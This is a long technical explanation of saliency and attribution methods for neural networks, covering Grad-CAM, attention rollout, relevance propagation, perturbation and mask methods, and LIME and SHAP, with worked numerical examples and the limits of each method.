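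Suppose a network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first has a 1 at top left and a weight of 0.5. The second has a 2 at bottom right and a weight of −0.25. All other cells are 0.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

Only the top-left cell remains, although the bottom-right cell counts against the class just as strongly. In a CAM network without a bias, the two cells would cancel and the class score would be 0, but the viewer would see only a region that supports the class.

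Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object and located it less well. Dropping the values makes sense for finding objects, but a user who wants to know why a score was low needs the negative cells. For this purpose, Selvaraju and colleagues offer a second map, which reverses the sign of the gradients before averaging. In the example, it would show only the bottom-right cell, at 0.5.

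The averaging in step 3 can also lose evidence. If the gradient is 1 in the left half of a feature map and −1 in the right half, the weight is 0 and the map contributes nothing, even if the pattern it detects appeared only on the left, where it raised the score.

For VGG-16, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM's maps had an error rate of 56.5% with one guess per image, compared with 61.1% for boxes based on the plain gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with the drop in score when they covered patches of the image. Over 2,510 photographs, Grad-CAM's rank correlation was weak at 0.254, but higher than guided backpropagation's 0.168.

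Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, imperceptibly to humans, so that VGG-16 assigned a probability above 0.9999 to "airliner" and about 10⁻²⁰ to "boxer". Grad-CAM's map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness, but it also means that a map can clearly highlight an object even when the classifier gives its class almost no probability.

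### The cost in resolution

In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, each cell of ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. The displayed map has 50,176 pixels but only 49 independent values, and interpolation produces the smooth contours between them. If the weathervane and the ridge of the roof fall in the same cell, the map cannot separate them.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, CAM located objects more accurately with a finer grid. With GoogLeNet's original 7 by 7 grid, its localisation error with five guesses was 49.3%, little better than the 50.6% they report for gradient maps. When they removed several layers to get a 14 by 14 grid and retrained the network, the error fell to 43.0%.

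Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", this highlighted the animal's stripes and pointed ears. The coarse map selects the region, but the detail within it comes from guided backpropagation, which has the faults described earlier.

Two well-known variants change how Grad-CAM weights the feature maps. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted average of the positive ones, which helps when a photograph contains several objects of the same class. Score-CAM uses no gradients. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as using the activation maps as masks and measuring their effect on the class score. This takes one forward pass per feature map, and ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps in its last convolutional layer.

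### Attention weights are not attributions

ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. It represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token and adds a class token that belongs to no patch. After the last layer, the network computes the class scores from the class token alone.

Each layer computes three lists of numbers from every token, called its query, key and value. The better one token's query matches another's key, the higher the attention weight between them. Each token's weights add up to 1, and the layer updates the token with the weighted sum of the values. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, each with 12 sets of weights known as heads, so one photograph produces 144 grids of attention weights.

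A 14 by 14 map of the class token's attention weights in the last layer shows how much of each patch's value enters the mixture, but not how that value affects a class score. Suppose the class token gives a patch of sky a weight of 0.8 and the weathervane 0.2. If the sky's value has no effect on the "flagpole" score, while the weathervane's would add 5 at full weight, the two patches contribute 0 and 1, yet the attention map peaks at the sky. The map is also the same for "barn" and every other class, because the network computes the weights without reference to any chosen class.

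A further problem with attention in later layers is that each token already contains information from many patches. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured the effect in a six-layer text model that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, recorded the change in the model's prediction, and compared these changes with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the others.

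### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original input. A transformer layer adds its output to the token that came in, so part of each token passes through unchanged. Rollout represents this by averaging the attention matrix W of each layer, itself an average over heads, with the identity matrix I:

A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers. This adds up the weights of all paths from each input token to the class token, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

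This matters, for example, in a two-layer network with a class token and two patches, P and Q. In both layers, the class token gives P an attention weight of 0.6 and Q a weight of 0.4. In the first layer, P attends only to Q, and Q attends only to itself. Rollout scores Q higher than P, 0.45 to 0.30, because half of what the class token gets from P in the second layer came from Q in the first.

In the verb task, rollout raised the correlation in the last layer from 0.29 to 0.71. The improvement may not hold for other models. When Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients in DistilBERT, a larger language model, the correlation was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Rollout ignores the values and the other calculations in each layer, and it is still not specific to a class. The lack of a class matters less when a photograph has only one object. For that reason, Kibria and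 Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, use rollout on photographs of single birds, alongside a class-specific version.

### Relevance for a chosen class

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, keep rollout's multiplication of layers but make each matrix depend on the class. Their method combines layer-wise relevance propagation with gradients:

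1. Pass relevance back from the chosen class through the whole network, which gives every attention weight a relevance R.
2. Back-propagate from the class score to get the gradient ∇A with respect to every attention weight.
3. Multiply the two, keep only the positive products, average over the heads, and add the identity matrix.
4. Multiply the matrices of all the layers, take the row for the class token, and arrange its patch scores in the 14 by 14 grid.

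Apart from a constant factor, the matrices for one layer are

Rollout: I + mean over heads of A
Chefer and colleagues: I + mean over heads of (∇A · R)⁺

where the multiplication is entry by entry and the plus sign means that negative products become zero.

The first step needed new rules because LRP's proportional rule becomes unstable when the two branches that meet at an addition in a transformer nearly cancel. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance assigned to the branches so that each branch's total lies between zero and the relevance that arrived at the addition. The same rescaling conserves relevance where attention multiplies two matrices, an operation that would otherwise create or destroy it.

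Both R and ∇A depend on the class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog can produce a different map for each animal. As in Grad-CAM, the map omits evidence against the class. Researchers were still refining this approach in 2026, for example in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026). The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) treats this approach as the main alternative to displaying attention.

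### Maps for vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and generates a text reply. It computes a logit for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, rather than for each class in a fixed list. A map can therefore explain the logit of one token in the reply.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, do this by splitting the logit into contributions. Each attention head adds its output to a running total, which the model converts into logits at the end. The direct contribution of image patch p to a token's logit is

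c_p = Σ_l Σ_j α_(l,j,p) · v_(l,j,p)

where α is the attention weight of patch p for head j in layer l, and v is the amount that the patch's value would add to the logit at full weight. This supplies the factor that raw attention lacks, the effect of the value. Negative contributions again become zero. The model computes most of these quantities anyway while it writes, so the map needs no extra forward or backward pass.

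The method leaves out what a patch contributes indirectly through other tokens and through the layers between the attention steps. Gong and colleagues concede that gradients or hiding parts of the image may therefore give more accurate maps. To test their maps, they blanked out the highest-scoring pixels and measured how likely the model still was to give its original reply, on a scale where the full image scores 100 and a blank image 0. A lower score means that the blanked-out pixels mattered more. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on 1,000 photographs. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers, and Token Activation Map (TAM) is a method designed for models that generate text.

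| Method | 5% of pixels removed | 15% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.2 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| Raw attention | 84.4 | 78.9 | 73.5 |
| TAM | 83.9 | 79.3 | 73.3 |
| Attention rollout | 84.8 | 71.6 | 58.5 |
| AttnLRP | 76.4 | 64.2 | 52.9 |
| Gong and colleagues | 71.0 | 59.5 | 50.3 |

The new method did less well on the reverse test, which restores the top pixels to a blank image. With 15% of the pixels restored, it scored 14.4 and TAM scored 23.5.

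Gong and colleagues wanted a map that takes little compute because they use it in training. For each of about 8,000 questions, a box marks the part of the image a person would need to answer it. They reward the model for the share of the map that falls inside the box, as well as for a correct answer and the right format. For models that write out their reasoning first, the map follows attention from the image to the reasoning and then to the answer. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share inside the box rose from 19% to 30% on test questions.

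They interpret a high share as a sign of faithful reasoning. However, comparing a map with the box measures plausibility, which is how well the map matches what a person would have pointed to, rather than faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model used. Training could improve the map while the decisive information takes one of the indirect routes that the map ignores. There is some evidence that the model's behaviour changed too, since average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5% higher than after the same training without the map reward.

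*AnswerMap* (2026) describes a method that works entirely from the model's answers. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands and shows the model each band alone, asking whether the band contains what the query describes. The probability of "yes" is the band's score, and each cell of the map is the product of its row and column scores:

M_ij = p_i(row) · p_j(column)

A row score of 0.9 and a column score of 0.8 are multiplied to give their shared cell 0.72. The whole map takes 16 forward passes, compared with 65 for covering the 64 cells one at a time. The method needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it also works on closed models that provide these, such as GPT-6-sol. But two objects in different rows and columns create false peaks in the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column.

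*AnswerMap* compared its maps with the point the model gave when asked to locate an object. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the map ranked the cell containing this point above a random cell 82% of the time, compared with 66% for a later version of Chefer and colleagues' relevance method and 38% for attention in its best layer. A second test used questions about text in photographs that the model had answered correctly. Greying out the map's top eight cells changed 53% of the answers, compared with 37% for the relevance method, 19% for attention and 8% for random cells. Ranking cells by covering them one at a time came closest, at 49%. On three other models it was within one percentage point of *AnswerMap*, but it took four times as much computation.

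In both tests, a map scores well if it finds the relevant object or text, so an accurate object detector might do well without containing any information about this particular model. Answering the band questions is also a different task from the model's original one. If the model had predicted a bottle's brand from its shape, it could still answer "yes" for the bands that contain the label, and the map would then peak at text that had not influenced the prediction.

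## How does hiding parts of an image show which parts matter?

Perturbation methods hide part of an image, run the classifier again and measure that part's importance by how much the class score changes. Anyone can check a result by making the same edit. The simpler methods are model-agnostic, so they also work on closed models. Perturbation methods can't try every combination of parts because an image has far too many, and their results depend on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the hidden part.

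### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a classifier had identified the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Plotted by position, these probabilities form a map in which low values mark the important areas. Many later versions record the drop in the score instead, so that high values mark them:

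importance of patch p = f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The most probable class was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. The strongest feature map therefore does not necessarily respond to the part of the image that matters most to the classification.

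The size of the square strongly affects the map. A large square can hide the dog's whole face, but the map then can't separate the eyes from the nose. A very small square leaves so much of any pattern visible that the classifier may still recognise it. Ancona and colleagues found that occlusion maps focused on the main subject only with larger squares.

The square's size and step length also determine how many forward passes occlusion takes. On a 224 by 224 image, a square of 64 by 64 pixels that moves 8 pixels at a time takes 441 passes, one for each position. Moving it one pixel at a time would take 25,921. Occlusion is still in use. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) moves a window of 5 by 5 pixels one pixel at a time and gives each pixel the average score of all the windows that contain it.

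Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose the barn had a weathervane at each end of its roof, and either one was enough to produce the "flagpole" score. Covering either one would leave the score unchanged, so the map would show both as unimportant. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) states more generally that occlusion may not detect the influence of a combination of pixels that the patch cannot cover all at once. Occlusion measures only what a patch adds when the rest of the image is visible.

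### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many parts at once, in random combinations. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and make each cell visible (1) or hidden (0) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by interpolation, which gives the cells soft edges.
3. Cut out a mask of 224 by 224 pixels at a random offset, so that the edges fall in different places each time.
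4. Multiply the photograph by the mask, which darkens the hidden parts, and record the class score.
5. Repeat this with thousands of masks. For each pixel, average the scores of the masks that leave it visible.

If I is the image, M a random mask and λ a pixel, the importance of the pixel is

S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. With N masks, the method estimates this as

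S(λ) ≈ Σ_i f(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ) / (N · E[M])

where E[M] is the average value of the mask, here 0.5. Because interpolation produces values between 0 and 1, a half-darkened pixel counts as half visible.

RISE uses a coarse grid for two reasons. Hiding pixels independently can make the score change erratically, much as tiny alterations to a photograph can fool a classifier. It would also allow 2^50,176 combinations, compared with 2^49 for the coarse grid. Even 2^49 is about 563 trillion, so RISE tries only a tiny sample.

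Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Each mask requires a forward pass, so a map for ResNet-50 takes about 18 times as many passes as the 441-position occlusion map. They acknowledge that the method is computationally heavy and that the maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects differ in size.

In one example, ResNet-50 assigned some probability to "cow" for a photograph of several sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. The procedure works for any model that returns a number. Petsiuk and colleagues also applied it to a captioning model, using the probability of the next word as the score, and made separate maps for "horse" and "carriage".

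### Why the same scores give different maps

Suppose an image has only two regions, A and B, and the classifier gives these scores:

| Visible regions | Class score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.8 |
| B only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Occlusion starts from the full image and hides one region at a time. Hiding region A lowers the classifier's score from 0.9 to 0.2, so A gets an importance of 0.7. Hiding region B lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8, so B gets 0.1. RISE gives each region the average score of the images in which it is visible, so A gets (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and B gets (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55.

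B's 0.55 is only slightly above 0.5, the average of all four scores, which is the value a region that never affected the score would get. A region that lowered the score would get a positive value below 0.5. RISE values therefore rank regions within one map, and zero has no special meaning. We can't compare a 0.55 in one photograph with a 0.55 in another, because the average score differs between photographs. Subtracting the average gives 0.35 for A and 0.05 for B.

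RISE has an advantage over occlusion when evidence appears twice. If the score is 0.9 when either or both regions are visible and 0.1 when neither is, occlusion gives both regions 0. RISE gives each of them 0.9, compared with 0.7 for an irrelevant region, so both stand out. However, the map does not show that either region is enough on its own.

### Learned masks

Most random masks reveal little, so another approach is to search for one informative mask. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) use gradient descent to adjust a mask m, whose values run from 0 (deleted) to 1 (kept). They describe two such searches, which they call games.

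The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the decision. It minimises

λ · Σ(1 − m) + f_c(masked image)

where the sum is the deleted area, f_c is the score of the chosen class and λ sets how much each deleted pixel costs. The preservation game looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the decision, and minimises

λ · Σm − f_c(masked image)

The deletion and preservation games can select quite different regions. If either of two weathervanes in an image is enough for the classifier to predict "flagpole", the deletion game has to remove both, while the preservation game keeps only one. If both are necessary for that prediction, the deletion game removes one and the preservation game keeps both. A viewer who has only one of the masks cannot tell which case applies.

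Fong and Vedaldi found that an unconstrained search tends to find masks that exploit quirks of the network. In one photograph, the mask added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting a pole. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. Such a mask fools the classifier without showing what the classifier relied on in the original photograph.

They discourage these artefacts in three ways. The search adjusts a mask of only 28 by 28 cells, which the method then enlarges. It shifts the image slightly against the mask at random, so a pattern that works only at one exact alignment is of little use. It also penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. The deletion game then minimises

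λ₁ · Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ · Σ|∇m|^β + average over shifts of f_c(masked image)

where ∇m is the rate at which the mask changes from cell to cell. The search takes 300 iterations, far fewer passes than RISE. But it needs gradients, so it does not work on a model that returns only scores, even though Fong and Vedaldi call it model-agnostic.

Because the result is an explicit edit to the image, it can be checked by hand. A mask for "chocolate sauce" covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar. The suggested explanation is that the training images of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the images inspected. For a truck, another saliency method had highlighted the back bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850, so it was not supporting the decision.

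The penalties cause a problem of their own, because the score, the area and the smoothness have no common unit. Different values of λ₁ and λ₂ give different masks, with no clear way to choose between them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fix the area. For each fraction a of the image, they find the smooth mask m_a that keeps the score as high as possible. They then report the smallest area that reaches a chosen score:

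a* = min{a : f_c(image under m_a) ≥ target score}

Any smaller mask of the same smooth kind should score below the target. Fong and colleagues tried six mask areas between 5% and 80% of the image, with 1,600 iterations for each mask, and used the full image's score as the target. At 5%, the masks kept parts such as a banjo's fretboard or an elephant's tusk. For a porcupine, about 15% of the photograph scored higher than the whole, so some of the rest must have lowered the porcupine score.

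Their pictures can also mislead. They black out the area outside the mask for clarity, but the classifier received a blurred version of it. A viewer may conclude that the visible part was enough on its own, although the blurred surroundings could have contributed colours and rough shapes.

If a classifier relies on a dog's outline but not on the grass behind it, a smooth mask will still include some of the grass. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) address this in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* by masking edges, textures and smooth areas instead of pixels. Their method, ShearletX, can keep the outline without the grass. They also prove that, for an idealised continuous image, ShearletX cannot create edges that were not in the original. It may distort colours that the classifier does not need, so viewers need to know how to interpret the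 result.

### One image, several sufficient regions

Some methods look for minimal sufficient regions, which keep the score above a threshold, but only if no part of them is hidden. *What made you do this?* (2018) finds them by backward selection. The algorithm hides one pixel at a time, always the one whose removal lowers the score least, until the whole image is masked. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the score passes the threshold. Stopping when the score first drops below the threshold would be quicker, but in one image of a handwritten 9, the score later recovered, so stopping early would have left a much larger region than necessary.

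A sufficient region need not make sense to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. On average, less than 5% of an image's pixels were enough for 99% confidence, and people could not recognise anything in them. One ResNet-18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet-18, trained separately on the same data, reached only 25.8% on the first network's subsets.

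This could reflect quirks in how one network handles mostly blank images. Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets contain real statistical patterns, because new networks trained only on such subsets did almost as well on test images as networks trained on full images. That evidence is not conclusive, because the original network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so their arrangement could itself reveal the class.

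Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for larger regions. They divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a VGG network's original confidence. For about 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the area, were enough. When patches were chosen by Grad-CAM score, ten or fewer were enough for only about 50% of the photographs.

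Many photographs had more than one sufficient region. In a picture of a goldfinch, the classifier confidently predicted "goldfinch" from each of three regions, which included parts that ordinary saliency maps had marked as unimportant. Their figures leave it unclear how common this is. With their widest search, they report an average of 1.87 regions per photograph that share no patches, but they also report that 79% of photographs had exactly one such region and 18% had two to four. Those percentages imply a much lower average. If regions may share one patch, 31% of photographs had two to five. It is safer to conclude that a sizeable minority of photographs have several sufficient regions, and that a single mask for any of these leaves out alternatives.

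Shitole and colleagues display the alternatives in a structured attention graph, which starts from several sufficient regions and shows how the score falls as each region loses patches. In a user study, participants predicted how the network would respond when parts of such images were hidden. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that the graphs raised participants' accuracy from 57% to 86%, while ordinary heatmaps made no significant difference.

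### What should replace the hidden part?

No pixel value means "no information". Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, point out that a grey pixel indicates the colour grey. Black may be a reasonable choice for hiding parts of handwritten digits on a black background, but photographs have no colour that is always uninformative. A photograph with a grey square may also be unlike anything in the training data, which alone can lower the classifier's score.

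Yi and colleagues demonstrate this with a photograph of a bird that VGG19 labelled "ptarmigan" with a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with random values lowered the probability to 0.19. Doing the same to part of the background lowered it to 0.16, as if the background mattered more. When they used realistic replacements, changing the background made no notable difference. The earlier drop therefore came from the random values, not from the loss of the background.

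A classifier can also use the pattern of hidden areas as evidence for a class. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives the example of a convolutional network that classified a photograph of a flatworm, with several regions blacked out, as a crossword puzzle. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) comments that this answer is not totally unreasonable given the pattern of the mask. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. The soft edges of RISE's masks reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

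Learned masks often use blurring because it avoids sharp edges and keeps colours plausible. But blurring may remove too little information. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse information that remains. Blurring also hardly changes a uniform area. If a classifier relied on a clear blue sky, blurring the sky would leave the score almost the same, and the saliency map would fail to mark the sky as important.

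Another remedy is to try many plausible replacements and average the scores. Prediction difference analysis, by Zintgraf and colleagues, does this by drawing values that fit the rest of the image. It can take hours for a single image, according to Ancona and colleagues, and its simple statistical model of pixels produced the unrealistic fill in the ptarmigan example. Yi and colleagues instead use a neural network to generate each patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the area around it. Their map for the ptarmigan is highest at the bird. However, they acknowledge that a patch gets a high score only if it is relevant to the class and hard to predict. A short section of a flagpole would get a low score because it is easy to reconstruct from the pole above and below it.

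Generative networks can also fill larger holes. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) combines such a network with a learned mask. In one photograph of a fish, its map highlighted part of the surrounding net, which an earlier mask method had missed. Kolek and colleagues avoid generative fills because the generator may restore the feature that the mask deleted. The mask can then leave out something the classifier needs, which makes the explanation hard to interpret.

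The result also depends on what the generator can draw, so a user who relies on generated fills has to trust a second network. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) adds a generator to LIME, which normally greys out superpixels. The generated fills made LIME's maps more robust for scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, where the generator worked well.

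Vision transformers can process an image with parts missing, without anything put in their place. Each token includes its patch's position, so *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* proposes dropping the tokens of the hidden patches. In the flatworm example, a small vision transformer kept its original answer or gave a label that fitted the visible parts. This method can remove only whole patches, and the positions of the remaining tokens still reveal where the gaps are. It does not work for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, because their filters need a value for every pixel.

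## How do LIME and SHAP score image regions and words?

Like RISE, LIME and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) hide random combinations of features, record the model's score each time and summarise the results as one number per feature. But their features are usually units that a person can name, such as an image patch or a word, and the numbers are the weights of a simple additive model. Both methods work on text as well as images.

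### Superpixels and words as features

A single pixel means little to a viewer, and hiding one usually has little effect on the score. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore separate the features the model uses from those that appear in the explanation. An image classifier may receive 150,528 colour values, while the explanation refers to perhaps 50 superpixels, each present (1) or absent (0). In text, each 1 or 0 marks whether a word is present, even if the model represents words as long lists of numbers.

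The superpixels limit what the explanation can show. The segmentation does not depend on the classifier. If it merges the barn's thin weathervane with the sky behind it, they share one weight, and the viewer cannot tell which of them mattered. Zhou, Booth and colleagues note that the segmentation may also miss a barely visible artefact. Smaller superpixels reduce this problem, but they add more weights to estimate and make each patch harder to recognise.

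The presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain a prediction based on a property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Superpixels also cannot separate an outline from the texture beside it, so Kolek and colleagues mask edges and textures instead of regions.

Words have a similar problem, though they seem to be more natural units. LIME treats a text as a "bag of words", which ignores word order. When LIME switches off "not", it deletes every occurrence, so the word gets a single weight even if a review contains both "not good" and "not bad".

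### LIME, step by step

Given an input, a model f and a class, LIME works as follows:

1. Divide the input into superpixels or words.
2. Choose at random how many features to keep, then which ones.
3. Grey out the other superpixels, or delete the other words, and record the model's score f(z) for the altered input z.
4. Weight this sample by its closeness to the original: π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ is the kernel width.
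5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 N times.
6. Select K features with the Lasso, a type of regression that sets many weights to zero.
7. Fit a weighted sum g of these K features by minimising Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².
8. Display the features with the largest weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for texts and straight-line distance for images. With 5,000 samples, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees. Explaining a prediction of the Inception image network took about 10 minutes on the hardware of the time.

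One example in the LIME paper is a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "atheism". The word is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the class. In LIME's well-known experiment with huskies and wolves, the spurious feature is snow.

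A weighted sum may fit the model badly if features interact strongly even near the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can measure the quality of the fit on its own samples and show the user the result. Without that figure, the user can't tell from the map whether the fit is poor.

### Randomness and kernel width

Two runs of LIME on the same photograph can produce different weights because step 2 draws different samples. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise, since the weighting reduces the influence of distant samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, demonstrates several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Drawing more samples reduces the random variation but requires more queries to the model.

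The kernel width σ affects the result however many samples there are. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these scores to the phrase "not bad" and its parts:

| Words present | Positive score |
|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.7 |
| "not" only | 0.4 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

If σ is very large, all four versions count equally, and the best-fitting weighted sum is

g = 0.325 + 0.25 · not − 0.05 · bad

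where "not" and "bad" are 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit predicts 0.525 for the full phrase instead of 0.7, and it misses each of the other scores by the same 0.175.

With a smaller σ, the full phrase might have a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1. The best fit then gives "not" a coefficient of 0.46 and "bad" 0.16, so "bad" now supports the positive class. As σ shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach 0.6 and 0.3, which are the drops in score when each word is deleted from the full phrase. With a narrow kernel, the explanation describes the effect of small edits to the full phrase, while with a wide one it averages over all versions of the phrase. Either can be useful, but a reader who sees "bad" in red or green needs to know which one the highlighting shows.

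### The Shapley value

LIME's kernel and other settings are matters of judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive them instead from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team and the model's score as the winnings. The calculation starts with no features, adds them one at a time in some order, and credits each with the resulting change in the score. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

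For "not bad", there are two orders:

| Order | Credit to "not" | Credit to "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 |
| "bad" first | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The values add up to 0.2, the difference between the score for the phrase (0.7) and the score for the empty text (0.5). With M features, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

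where S runs over all sets of features that do not include i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee show that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and the baseline score add up to the model's score. This is completeness under another name.
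- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input gets an attribution of 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

LIME with its usual settings violates local accuracy, consistency or both. In the example with equal weights, its two weights match the Shapley values, but its prediction for the full phrase is wrong. But the proof of uniqueness assumes a fixed way of representing absent features, so two users who choose different baselines can get different Shapley values for the same photograph, and the proof gives no reason to prefer either baseline.

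Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with how people assign credit. In one task, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had either a fever or a cough, but 2 if the patient had both. In another, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and their joint pay was the highest of the three scores, $5. Shapley values give each symptom 1 point when the patient has both, and give the men $3, $2 and $0. Participants' answers (30 people in the first task, 52 in the second) agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. Because the participants knew the scoring rules, the result suggests that the division seems fair to people, but doesn't show that someone could work out an unknown rule from the attributions.

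### How SHAP approximates the values

An exact calculation needs the model's score for every subset of features. With 50 superpixels, there are 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 10¹⁵. A computer that classified 1,000 images per second would need roughly 36,000 years to score them all.

Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic version, samples subsets and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but it weights the samples differently. A subset with s of the M features present gets the weight

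π = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. For four features, this is 0.25 for a subset with one feature, 0.125 for two and 0.25 for three. Nearly empty and nearly complete inputs therefore count most, whereas LIME favours only those close to the original. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, which forces the fit to match those two scores exactly. Run on all subsets, this regression returns the exact Shapley values.

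Lundberg and Lee compared estimates of Shapley values on two small decision trees, repeating each estimate 200 times. For the same number of model evaluations, Kernel SHAP was more accurate than drawing random orders of features. LIME's values could differ significantly from the Shapley values, and more samples would not necessarily bring them closer. Kernel SHAP can also need many samples; Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 for their comparison on images of handwritten digits.

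SHAP also has to approximate the absence of a feature. Lundberg and Lee define the score for a subset S of visible features as the average score over all inputs that share those features, E[f(z) | z_S]. If only the barn's weathervane is visible, this is the average over all plausible photographs with that weathervane in that place. This average is rarely available, so Kernel SHAP usually treats the features as independent and fills in the missing ones with values from other data, whether or not they fit the scene. A cruder version uses a single average value for each missing feature. SHAP maps therefore depend on a baseline, as occlusion maps do. Researchers have since proved further limits on what one can infer about a model from SHAP values.

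### What happens to the interaction

Adding "bad" to the empty text lowers the score by 0.4, but adding it after "not" raises the score by 0.3. These effects nearly cancel in the average, so "bad" gets an attribution of only −0.05 in "not bad", even though it changes the score much more than that in both cases. Similarly, "not" lowers the score by 0.1 on its own but raises it by 0.6 when "bad" is there. For each word, the two effects differ by 0.7. This difference is the interaction between the words, and neither attribution shows it.

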